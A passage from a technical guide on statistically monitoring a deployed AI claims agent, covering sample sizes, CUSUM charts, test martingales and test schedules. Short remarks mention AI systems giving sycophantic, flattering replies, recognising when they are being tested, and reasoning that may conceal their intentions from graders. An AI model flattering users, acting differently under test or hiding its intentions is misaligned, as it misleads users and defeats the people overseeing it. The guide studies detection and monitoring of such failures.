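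### What replay misses

Replay covers only the kinds of case people have already brought to the system, so it misses new kinds, as a fixed test set does. People may also give a new version different work if it has new abilities or tools.

Replaying real cases also doesn't show how people respond to the new version. Deployment simulation generates one reply and stops. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those turns were not real users' reactions. A replay could have caught flattering replies from the sycophantic update OpenAI released in April 2025 if a grader had looked for flattery, but it could not have shown how people would behave after weeks of it. Similarly, if an updated claims agent accepts blurred invoices, fraudsters may start to send more of them.

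The forecasts also depend on the graders, whose mistakes can distort a low rate. Some of OpenAI's categories require evidence of what the model intended, which the graders look for in its reasoning. The graders will become less reliable if models' reasoning shows less of their intentions.

Detecting rare harms requires very large samples. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. Even a replay of every claim the insurer handles in a month could miss a rare but ruinous mistake. Williams and colleagues suggest that future replays could include more risky conversations and correct for the oversampling.

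Adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a system fail, are still better for rare and severe harms because testers create the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it to turn up in the sample. AISI's test, for example, gave GPT-6 Astra hundreds of opportunities to attack outside targets, which ordinary conversations would seldom provide. Testers can also test a new tool before any customer has used it. The results show that a failure is possible and whether a repair works, but not how often the failure will occur in live use.

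The tests designed to reveal the worst behaviour are also among those that models recognise most easily. The insurer can reduce this problem by making difficult cases from real claims, changing one document and leaving the customer's history and the rest of the file as they were. It should then run the detector on the altered files, because an invoice that contradicts the rest of the file could also show the model that it is being tested.

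## Telling a real decline from noise

Suppose handlers grade 500 live claims in July and find 21 wrong, so the agent's accuracy is 95.8%, down from 97% at graduation. The agent may have got worse, but an unchanged agent would do at least this badly in about 8% of months. In August 2025, Anthropic similarly struggled to tell the first complaints about Claude from the normal variation in users' feedback.

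### Two questions, two tests

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, separate the question of whether the cases have changed from the question of whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount. Organisations often merge the two. The paper frames each as a hypothesis test, in which the tester starts with a default assumption, H₀, and rejects it in favour of the alternative, H₁, only if the data would be unlikely under H₀.

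- **Shift test.** H₀: P_old = P_new. H₁: P_old ≠ P_new. Here P is the distribution of cases.
- **Performance test.** H₀: M_old − M_new ≤ τ. H₁: M_old − M_new > τ. Here M is a score such as accuracy, and τ is the largest fall the organisation will tolerate.

A variant of the performance test compares M_new with a fixed floor, such as the insurer's 96%, instead of with the old score. Dolin and colleagues write about predictive models in medicine and leave out language models, but both comparisons make sense for any system whose outputs someone can grade.

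The cases an AI system handles can change without harming its performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. A test for data shift detected the new disease after a delay, but the model's average AUC across 14 findings hardly changed. The average could stay steady even if results got worse for some patients. When the researchers simulated a change in the mix of hospitals, the overall scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual conditions were more likely to change.

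Performance can also fall while the cases stay the same, as happened during Anthropic's server faults of August 2025. One fault made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours, according to a company notice quoted by Willison in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Comparing users' requests from before and after the fault began would not have revealed it.

An alarm from a shift test is weak evidence of harm. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal representation of two X-ray models in six ways that left every output the same to many decimal places. A shift test on the representation raised an alarm all six times, and a test on the outputs never did. Across 30 kinds of image change, from blur to rotation, the representation test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. Shift tests can also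 miss large changes when the sample is small. In Kore and colleagues' simulations, 4,000 images were enough to detect a 40% increase in the proportion of male patients, but 500 were never enough.

In Dolin and colleagues' diagram, the performance test runs only after another test has found a change in the data. This reduces grading, but an insurer that followed it would miss a fault in its own software. The insurer would do better to grade some claims every month, whether or not the data has changed, and use any detected changes to decide where to grade more.

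### How many graded cases a test needs

The number of cases needed depends on how small a decline the insurer wants to detect and how often it can accept being wrong. A common choice is a one-sided test, which looks only for declines, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. Such a test flags an unchanged agent 5% of the time and an agent that has declined by the chosen amount 80% of the time.

Let p₀ be the old error rate and p₁ the higher rate the insurer wants to detect. If it treats p₀ as known, the number of graded cases is approximately

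n = [ (1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal curve values for 5% and 80%. For a fall in accuracy from 97% to 95%, p₀ is 0.03 and p₁ is 0.05, so n is about 540. On 540 claims, an unchanged agent would make about 16 errors and one whose accuracy had fallen to 95% would make 27. The insurer would raise the alarm at about 23.

| What the insurer wants to detect | Graded cases |
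|---|---|
| Fall from 97% to 95%, old rate treated as known | 540 |
| Fall from 97% to 95%, both rates estimated | 1,190 on each side |
| Fall from 97% to 96%, old rate treated as known | 1,990 |
| Proof that a fall from 97% to 95% exceeds a tolerance of 1 point, old rate treated as known | 2,560 |

The first row understates the number of claims needed, because the insurer's 97% comes from only 1,000 claims and has its own margin of error. The insurer can't add to that set afterwards, so it would need roughly 1,400 new claims for the same power. Halving the fall nearly quadruples the number of claims needed. The last row is the performance test with τ set at one point. This tolerance prevents alarms over trivial declines but makes real ones harder to prove. The test needs almost five times as many cases as the first row because it has to distinguish 95% from 96% instead of from 97%.

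Rare, serious errors are a separate problem because a good sample may contain none. After n cases without an error, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3/n. This **rule of three** comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n clean cases in a row when the true error rate is p, equal to 5% and solving for p. To show that the agent pays a sanctioned person in fewer than 1 in 10,000 claims, the insurer needs 30,000 clean cases. At 500 graded claims a month, that takes five years, and the supplier will probably replace the model several times in that period.

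Even an agent with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing this test by getting through 30,000 cases without an error. One error raises the upper limit on the estimated rate to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the insurer would then need about 47,000 cases in total, with no second error, to bring the limit back down to the permitted rate. These figures also hold only if graders notice every serious error. If they catch 80%, the insurer needs 37,500 cases instead of 30,000. For errors this rare, using a program to check every payment against the sanctions list is far more practical than grading a sample.

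### Comparing versions on the same cases

The insurer needs far fewer graded claims to test an update if it runs both versions on the same claims, as it can with a fixed test set or a replay. Suppose that on 2.5% of claims the new version is wrong and the old one is right, and the reverse is true for 0.5%. Accuracy has fallen by two percentage points, and the insurer needs about 460 claims to detect the drop with the same false-alarm rate and power. If it tested each version on a separate sample, it would need 1,190 claims per version.

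The insurer needs fewer claims because the two versions' errors overlap. If the errors were unrelated, it would again need about 1,190 claims, but it could still test both versions on the same set and so grade half as many in total as with separate sets.

### The cost of looking again

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. If the insurer runs an independent test each month for a year, an unchanged agent has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of passing all twelve, which leaves a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. An organisation that investigates several false alarms may start to ignore later ones.

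The simplest remedy, the **Bonferroni correction**, divides the 5% among the twelve tests, so that each has a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. To keep 80% power, the insurer would have to grade about 1,000 claims each month instead of 540. It would also have to decide in advance how many tests to run.

The problem also arises if the insurer keeps adding claims to one sample and recalculates the result after each one. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this with a bound that should have been wrong 10% of the time. The bound had that error rate when they checked it once at a sample size chosen beforehand, but when they checked it continuously up to 1,000 cases, the chance of at least one mistake quickly rose above 10%. Bonferroni corrections reduced the mistakes but made the bound much looser than one designed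 for repeated checking.

### The CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence from week to week, so that several slightly bad weeks can raise an alarm that none of them would raise alone. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control. As Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, researchers on drift usually call an equivalent method the Page–Hinkley test. After each new result Xᵢ, the running total becomes

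Uᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ − μ₀ − K)

Here μ₀ is the normal result, and K is half the rise the organisation wants to detect quickly. The total, U, starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a long run of good results can't offset a later decline. The organisation raises an alarm when U exceeds a limit H, which it sets according to how often it can accept a false alarm.

Suppose the insurer grades 100 random claims a week. It expects 3 errors and wants to detect a rise to 5, so K is 1 and each week it adds the number of errors minus 4. It sets H at 7. In this invented example, accuracy falls to 95% at the start of week 5.

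| Week | Errors | Errors minus 4 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | +2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | +3 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | +1 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | +2 | 7 |
| 11 | 5 | +1 | 8 (alarm) |

With these settings, an unchanged agent causes a false alarm about once in nine years, and a fall to 95% takes about eight weeks to detect on average. If the insurer instead judged each week separately and raised an alarm at 9 errors, it would get a false alarm about every six years and take 16 weeks on average to detect the same fall. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) shows the same advantage on escalator maintenance records. Its CUSUM chart reached even a strict alarm limit by the 16th observation, while a chart that treated each observation separately never raised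 an alarm.

Raising the alarm limit, H, reduces false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, measured this trade-off in 48 runs covering 16 diseases. Each run had 40 periods, with a shift introduced at period 20. The limits are multiples of the standard deviation under normal conditions.

| Limit | Runs in which the chart detected the shift | Mean delay when detected | False alarms |
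|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 periods | 59 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 periods | 27 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 periods | 11 |

Doubling the limit removed about four fifths of the false alarms, but it added about 1.4 periods of delay and missed three more shifts. Even the lowest limit missed seven shifts, and the mean delay excludes missed shifts, so the trade-off may be less favorable than it looks. The 59 false alarms came from only 11 of the runs, so an average false-alarm rate would be a poor guide to the rate for any one disease.

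A CUSUM chart can also check a model's calibration, meaning whether its stated risks match actual rates. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study of seven kidney-injury models whose calibration worsened over nine years even though they still ranked patients well. In Franck and colleagues' chart, each outcome raises or lowers a running total according to how much better or worse a miscalibrated model would have predicted it. For example, if the model gives a patient a 20% risk and the chart is looking for a doubling of the odds, the risk used for comparison is 33%. The total rises by ln(0.33/0.20), or about 0.51, if the patient falls ill, and drops by about 0.18 otherwise. In simulations, the chart ran for an average of 205 to 234 steps before a false alarm and took 14 to 43 steps to detect real miscalibration.

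The false-alarm figures depend on knowing the normal result and how much it varies. The insurer's graduation score is compatible with a true error rate of 4%, and at that rate its chart would raise a false alarm roughly twice a year. Extreme results can also cause more false alarms than planned. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) set CUSUM limits from the variance of past data and met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 configurations. In the worst case, false alarms came about five times as often as planned. A calibration method that allowed for extreme values improved this, but it lengthened the typical detection delay by 22% in the main run. The insurer avoids the problem by counting errors, but would face it if it charted the money lost, since one wrongly paid fire claim could outweigh a hundred small mistakes.

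### Tests that stay valid at every look

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm, and its design controls only the average time until it does. Other methods limit the chance of ever raising one by using a **confidence sequence**, a series of intervals that the analyst updates as results arrive. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true value. The intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals, but staff can check them as often as they like and stop at any time.

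Podkopaev and Ramdas use them in a performance test:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as one point, and an acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm, such as 5%. Split that chance between steps 2 and 3.
2. Calculate an upper bound on the old error rate from the original test set.
3. After each newly graded case, or each batch, calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began.
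4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The test measures errors rather than inputs, so harmless shifts in the inputs don't set off the alarm. When the researchers altered pictures of handwritten digits, only moving the digit within the picture consistently set it off, although a person would arguably find that change the least disruptive.

The guarantee makes the test cautious. The insurer's 30 errors in 1,000 claims give an upper bound of about 4.3% on the original error rate. With a tolerance of one point, the test raises an alarm only when the lower bound on the new error rate exceeds 5.3%. If the agent's error rate rises to 5%, the insurer will probably never get an alarm, however many claims it grades. Without the tolerance, it could detect the rise, but only after grading more than 3,300 claims. A larger graduation set would help more than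 further monitoring.

A **test martingale** expresses the same idea as a bet. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) start with a wealth of 1 and bet against the claim that the error rate is at or below a limit ε. After each result, they multiply the wealth by

1 + λ(z − ε)

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and λ is the size of the bet, which they must fix before seeing the result. If the claim is true, no betting strategy can expect to make money. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, so an alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever being false.

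Suppose the insurer's limit is 4% and it sets λ at 0.5. Each wrong settlement multiplies the wealth by 1.48 and each correct one by 0.98. After 100 claims, the wealth is about 0.7 with 4 errors and about 3.6 with 8. If the agent's error rate is 6%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 660 claims. If the error rate is 5%, it takes about 7,300 claims with this λ, and about 2,500 with a smaller λ suited to the smaller rise. Timans and colleagues therefore adjust λ as they go, using only earlier results.

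The bet's main weakness is that earlier good results delay the detection of a later decline. If the agent first settles 1,000 claims with a 3% error rate, the wealth falls to about 0.0004. A rise to 6% then takes about 2,400 claims to detect instead of 660, because the wealth has to recover first. Podkopaev and Ramdas's running average has the same weakness. Timans and colleagues found that using only recent results shortens the delay but raises the risk of false alarms.

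Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a sounder remedy, which is to start a new test at regular intervals and raise an alarm when any of them does. The guarantee is then that a false alarm takes at least 1/δ intervals on average. With a new test every week and δ at 1/500, the insurer would get a false alarm at most about once in ten years on average. But the wealth has to reach 500 instead of 20, so a rise to 6% takes about 1,400 claims to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents another method for the same purpose and shows that larger rises in errors are detected sooner on average.

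AI grading can shorten these delays. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines prediction-powered inference with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. At each step, the monitor received one case with a true answer and 15 with answers supplied by another model.

| Task | Error rate passed the limit | Alarm with true answers only | Alarm with both kinds |
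|---|---|---|---|
| Language model answering questions | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |
| Image classifier | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |

The combined method cut the delay by 12% on the questions and 20% on the images. The alarm came sooner with a better labelling model, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a small Qwen model. On the images, a method that used no true answers raised no alarm in the period studied. The gains from 15 extra cases per step were modest, and even the fastest alarm came well after the error rate had passed the limit. The standard setting also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Lowering that chance would have meant longer delays.

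### Slow declines and moving baselines

Every method that compares new results with old ones depends on which old results it uses. Franck and colleagues note that quality control normally fixes the baseline, μ₀, at a target or at the average from an initial trial period, whereas drift detection most often uses the average of all results so far. A running average removes the need to choose a baseline, but it includes results from any slow decline, which makes the decline look smaller.

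Suppose the agent's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, from 3% to 5.4% after two years, and the insurer uses a CUSUM chart with K set to one percentage point. With a fixed baseline, the chart's running total starts to climb steadily after 10 months. If the baseline is the average of all earlier months, this takes 19 months, by which time the error rate is 4.9%. If the baseline is the average of the last three months, the error rate is always just 0.2 points above it, so the total never climbs steadily and any alarm is due to chance.

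The same thing can happen with updates. If the insurer allows a one-point drop and compares each version only with the one before, five updates that each lower accuracy by half a point will all pass, though together they lower it to 94.5%. The insurer should therefore also compare each new version with the graduation score. Dolin and colleagues list detecting gradual decline as an open problem, especially in small groups of patients.

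### Many slices at once

Testing each type of claim separately produces more false alarms. If the insurer tests 20 types with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, it should expect one false alarm every month from an unchanged agent. The insurer also has to grade far more claims, because detecting a fall from 97% to 95% in every type takes 540 claims per type, or 10,800 in all.

A Bonferroni correction would limit the chance of any false alarm but miss more real declines. The insurer could instead limit the **false discovery rate**, the expected share of alarms that are false. Dolin and colleagues suggest two procedures for this, SAFFRON and e-BH. e-BH works directly with the wealth from test martingales. With 20 slices and a 5% limit, a single slice needs a wealth of 400 to raise an alarm, but the insurer can also raise alarms for two slices that have each reached 200, or four that have each reached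 100. This suits a fault that affects several types of claim at once. For a problem in one small slice, the threshold is no lower than with a Bonferroni correction. Timans and colleagues' guarantee covers each monitored limit separately, so it does not replace such a procedure.

Dolin and colleagues also propose a test for changes that cancel out in the average. It checks whether the joint distribution of the cases' features and the system's correctness on each case has changed. If the agent gets worse at storm damage claims and better at routine ones, its average accuracy may stay the same, but this test can detect that its errors now fall on different kinds of claims. The test needs more graded cases as the number of features grows, so the insurer would probably have to limit it to a few, such as claim type and size.

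### When the same case gets different answers

A language-model agent may settle the same claim differently on two runs. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which researchers asked GPT-4 the same radiology questions several months apart, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that difference may be ordinary randomness rather than a change in the model. To find out how much, researchers would have to compare the 25.5% with how often the answer changes when they ask twice on the same day.

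The agent's randomness makes its score vary between runs, even on a fixed test set. Suppose the agent always settles 940 of the 1,000 graduation claims correctly and has an even chance on each of the other 60. Its average score is 97%, but two runs can differ by a point. Averaging five runs cuts this variation by more than half. It doesn't reduce the margin of error from having only 1,000 claims, since more runs add no new claims.

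A random sample of live claims needs no such adjustment. The agent settled each claim once, so the usual margin of error already covers both the choice of claims and the agent's randomness. Rerunning those claims later would measure what the agent might have done, rather than what customers received.

### Assumptions and what breaks them

| Method | What it needs | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size test | A sample size chosen beforehand and a single look | Staff check early and stop at the first bad result |
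| Paired comparison | Two versions that can run on the same cases | The supplier has withdrawn the old version |
| CUSUM chart | A correct baseline and a good estimate of normal variation | Too few baseline cases, or a few extreme results |
| Confidence sequence on the running average | True answers, independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum | A long good period before the decline, which delays the alarm |
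| Test martingale | A loss with a fixed maximum and bets fixed before each result | Someone chooses the bet after seeing the result |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | Some randomly chosen, human-graded cases in every period | Staff tune the AI grader on the same human grades |

Most of these methods assume that cases are independent, and for a claims insurer this is the assumption most likely to be false. A flood may produce hundreds of similar claims, and if the agent misreads one surveyor's report, it may make errors on every claim that relies on that report. Suppose claims come in groups of ten, and the correlation between errors within a group is 0.2. The insurer then needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many claims, so the 540 for a simple test becomes about 1,500. If it ignores the grouping, its real false-alarm rate will be well above 5%. Drawing claims at random from the whole month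 reduces the problem, because fewer of the sampled claims come from the same group.

Timans and colleagues' test doesn't require independent cases, but its default assumption is still strict. The expected error rate, given everything that happened before, must stay below the limit at every step. One bad week of flood claims can break that assumption even if the agent meets the limit over the year. An alarm would then be correct under the test's definition, but the insurer would still have to decide whether one bad week counts as a decline.

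## How often to test

The claims agent keeps settling about 3,300 claims a day between tests. The right testing frequency depends on how many wrong settlements the insurer can accept before someone acts, and on the cost of each test.

### What a longer interval costs

A decline can begin at any time between two tests, so on average half the interval passes before the next one. Handlers then need time to grade the cases, and engineers need time to act. If the first test after the decline detects it, then

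extra errors = rise in error rate × cases per day × (half the interval + days to grade + days to act)

Suppose the agent's error rate rises from 3% to 5%, adding about 67 wrong settlements a day, and grading the results and acting on them takes five days in total.

| Tests | Average wait for the next test | Days to grade and act | Extra wrong settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days | 45 days | 5 | 3,330 |
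| Monthly | 15 days | 5 | 1,330 |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 5 | 570 |
| Daily | 0.5 days | 5 | 370 |

Testing weekly instead of monthly avoids more than 750 wrong settlements per decline, but testing daily avoids only 200 more. Even constant testing would leave 330, because the agent keeps making errors while people grade and repair. The insurer could avoid as many errors as daily testing does by keeping weekly tests and cutting the time for grading and repair from five days to two.

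Waymo's school-bus fault shows how long the later steps can take. The first known violation came 33 days after the faulty release, and Waymo took another 56 days to finish updating its cars. More frequent tests could have shortened only the first 33 days.

The formula underestimates the average wait because a test can miss a decline. A test on 540 graded claims misses a two-point fall one time in five, which raises the average wait with monthly tests from 15 days to about 22. Splitting the same work into weekly tests of 125 claims only reduces the wait to about 21 days, because each test has a 29% chance of detecting the fall, and the insurer gets roughly three times as many false alarms. Weekly grading is worthwhile if the insurer adds up the evidence from week to week, as a CUSUM chart does.

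Testing more often does not help when the test cannot detect the fault. The evaluations that Anthropic ran during the decline in Claude Code's quality in spring 2026 did not reproduce the problems at first, so running them every hour would have made no difference.

### Weighing errors against the cost of tests

Suppose it costs $20 to have a handler grade a claim, so a test on 540 claims costs $10,800. Each test also has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which costs $24,000 to investigate and so adds an average of $1,200 per test. Suppose also that the agent declines by two points twice a year. Each wrong settlement costs the insurer $150, and together the extra wrong settlements cost $10,000 for each day a decline lasts. For simplicity, assume again that the first test after a decline detects it.

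| Interval | Tests and false alarms, per year | Errors before the test | Errors during grading and repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $626,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 | $796,000 |
| 21 days | $209,000 | $210,000 | $100,000 | $519,000 |
| 30 days | $146,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $546,000 |
| 90 days | $49,000 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $1,049,000 |

The total is lowest when the cost of testing equals the cost of errors before the test, which happens at

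interval = √( 2 × cost per test / (declines per day × loss per day of decline) )

The formula gives an interval of about 21 days. It leaves out the time spent on grading and repair because that time is the same whatever the interval.

The insurer can only guess at most of these figures, but because of the square root, errors in them have a fairly small effect on the best interval. If declines are twice as common as the insurer thinks, the best interval shrinks by only 30%, to about 15 days. Testing every 30 days instead of every 21 costs about 5% more a year. Testing slightly too often also adds little cost, but weekly tests of this size would cost 50% more than the best schedule.

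How often to run a test depends on how much work it takes and how large a decline it needs to detect. Suppose a server fault raises the error rate by 20 points, or 667 wrong settlements a day. With monthly tests and five days to grade and act, the agent would make about 13,300 extra errors on average. A daily test on claims with stored answers needs no handlers, and if engineers act within a day, the figure falls to about 1,000. The daily test can use a small sample because a 20-point drop is easy to detect.

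### Calendar, event and continuous schedules

A calendar schedule runs a test on fixed dates, whether or not anyone knows of a change. This is its main strength, because new kinds of fraud appear without warning and a supplier may change a model without telling its customers. In an account from around the time it added Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its coding assistant, Copilot, GitHub describes running more than 4,000 offline tests on its live models every day. The tests included about 100 code repositories that staff had broken on purpose for a model to repair and more than 1,000 technical questions. If quality dropped, staff looked for the cause and sometimes changed the prompts.

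An event schedule runs a test when something changes, such as the model version, a prompt, a tool, a data source or the group of users. If the test comes before the release, the wait in the formula disappears, and a harmful change that fails the test never reaches customers. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes this approach for a system that reduces false alerts about leaked passwords and keys. Before launch, the team repeated its evaluation after every meaningful change to the prompt, the model, the inputs or the surrounding logic. It recorded the version of each and tested a new prompt and a new model separately before combining them, so that it could tell which one had changed the score.

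It is hard to decide which changes are "meaningful". One instruction to write shorter answers made Claude Code worse, though it might have looked harmless. The insurer can avoid having to decide by testing whenever any version number changes. But some events don't change a version number. Nobody touched the agent when the insurer began to cover electric bicycles, for example, so whoever approves a new product needs to tell the people who run the tests.

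A test before release can miss problems, so it makes sense to limit how many customers a change reaches at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic will add gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for a set time before reaching more users. If the insurer sends 5% of claims to a new version for a week, and that version makes two more errors per hundred claims, about 23 more customers get a wrong settlement, compared with about 470 in a full release. But those 23 errors are spread over fewer than 1,200 claims, so the insurer has to grade many of those claims to notice the increase.

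A continuous schedule checks cases as they arrive. This is clearly the best choice for rules that a program can apply, because the program can stop a duplicate payment before the money is sent. When people must grade the cases, continuous checking can still be slow to detect a change. A betting test for an error rate above 4% typically needs about 660 graded claims to detect a rise to 6%. At 125 graded claims a week, that takes more than five weeks, however often the result is updated. An AI grader can read every claim on the day it arrives, but a sudden rise in the number it flags could come from a change in the grader rather than an increase in errors.

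### Running part of a test set

Frequent tests are cheaper if the organisation runs only some of the cases each time. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies how much less accurate this makes the results, using an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's main benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run.

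The researchers had the results of 574 runs over 52 days, as developers changed the agent's models, prompts and tools. They used the first 287 runs to set up each method and the other 287 to test it. They compared four ways of estimating the score on the full benchmark:

- **Random sampling** picks questions by chance and reports the share that the agent passes.
- **Caching** skips questions that the agent has nearly always passed, or nearly always failed, in the past week. It assumes the usual result for those and runs the rest.
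- **A fixed subset** uses the same questions every time. In the version that worked best overall, the researchers sorted all the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took the middle question from each.
- **Adaptive testing** chooses each question in the light of the agent's earlier answers in the same run.

Adaptive testing relies on item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that an agent passes a question is

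p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the agent's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. The program picks the question with the highest value of p(1 − p), which is the one whose result is hardest to predict. An agent that is almost certain to pass a question reveals little by passing it. After each answer the program updates its estimate of θ, and at the end it uses the model to fill in the questions it did not run. A more elaborate version gives each agent several abilities, so that it can be strong on one kind of question and weak on another.

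The table shows how far the estimates were from the full score on average, in percentage points.

| Questions run | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

Caching did worst, with an error of 4.6 points when it ran 39% of the questions and 1.5 points when it ran 69%. This is to be expected, because it assumes that the agent still passes whatever it passed last week, which is what a re-test is supposed to check. Caching did better at ranking runs from best to worst, so it may be good enough for choosing between two drafts of a prompt.

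Although adaptive testing was the most accurate, She and Lin put the fixed subset into use, in sizes of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. It is simpler to operate, its questions can all run at the same time, and developers can compare two runs question by question. It also worked without adjustment on 299 runs from five other families of agent. With 200 questions, its average error on those runs was 1.47 points, against 1.86 for random sampling, though for one of the five families it was no better than random sampling. A subset built from a single day's 14 runs did about as well as one built from four weeks of data. She and Lin suspect this is because the agent was mature and changed little during the study.

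An average error of 1.4 points is large when the goal is to detect a two-point fall. If a subset is off by a similar amount in every run, much of the error cancels out when the organisation compares runs, but the study does not report how often this happens. She and Lin acknowledge that they did not measure missed declines or false alarms. Their results also show only how well a subset matches the full benchmark, which may differ from live work.

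She and Lin advise developers to rebuild the benchmark subset after a material change to the model, prompts, tools or software, or when results on individual questions shift for a sustained period. They also recommend running the full benchmark periodically and comparing the result with the estimate from the subset. They do not say how often, but developers can use the comparison as a guide. If the gap between the two results grows, the full runs are too far apart or the subset is out of date.

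### A schedule for the claims agent

The insurer can combine all three kinds of schedule, giving each test set the interval that suits its cost.

| When | What runs | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment | Programs check the payee, duplicate payments and the sanctions list | Breaches of written rules, before the money leaves |
| Every day | 200 claims from the development set, sent through the live servers with payments blocked | Server faults and other large drops |
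| Every week | Handlers grade 125 random live claims and update the CUSUM chart | Slow declines and new kinds of claim |
| Before any change to the model, prompt or tools | The full development set, the out-of-distribution sets and a replay of recent claims | Harm from that change |
| When a new product, data source or customer group arrives | Extra audits of the affected claims for the first few weeks | A weak slice that the weekly sample is too small to show |
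| Every quarter, and before a new model takes over | The sealed set, reported as a pass or a fail | Improvements that exist only on claims the developers have studied |

The daily test runs on the live servers for the same reason that Anthropic promised to test its own production systems continuously after its faults in 2025. A program can grade the test in minutes using stored answers. The test would not reliably detect a two-point fall, so the insurer should set its alarm for much larger ones. The weekly sample is meant to detect smaller declines. It needs about 6,500 human grades a year, as many as a monthly test on 540 claims, and those grades also show whether the AI grader still agrees with people.

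The sealed set runs least often because it becomes less useful with reuse and skilled handlers have to write replacement claims. More frequent runs would also add little. The sealed claims stay the same between replacements, so if the agent and its software have not changed either, a second run mostly measures the agent's randomness. The live work does change from week to week, but the weekly sample already covers it. A quarterly run fits the insurer's plan to replace 250 sealed claims each quarter.

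A smaller organisation could drop some layers. If an agent handles 50 claims a day, a two-point rise in its error rate adds one wrong settlement a day, and under the same assumptions a test on 540 claims would be worth running only about every five or six months. The organisation would do better to have a person read a few claims each week and put the rest of its effort into tests before each change.

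### Intervals that organisations state

The most detailed public schedules are in AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out how a company will check its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) each describe when the company will reassess a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes other companies' rules and the relevant laws and codes.

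| Organisation or rule | Stated timing |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every 3–6 months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds |
| OpenAI | A decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models, with lighter tests "from time to time" |
| Google | A new assessment when a later version has material gains that could undermine the case for its safety |
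| Microsoft, quoted by METR | A first-stage assessment at least every six months |
| Naver, quoted by METR | A goal of quarterly evaluation, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold |
| Amazon, quoted by METR | Before major updates that could meaningfully improve a model's abilities |
| EU Code of Practice, quoted by METR | An updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models |
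| California's SB 53, quoted by METR | A summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

These intervals are a poor guide for the claims insurer. The frameworks are meant to detect whether a model has become more dangerous, which usually happens when a developer improves it, while the insurer wants to know whether its agent has become worse at its job. OpenAI, for example, will not consider its six-monthly update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, although other events, such as a serious incident, can prompt one. That is reasonable for OpenAI's purpose, but a storm or a new policy rule can cause the claims agent to start making thousands of errors while its capabilities stay the same.

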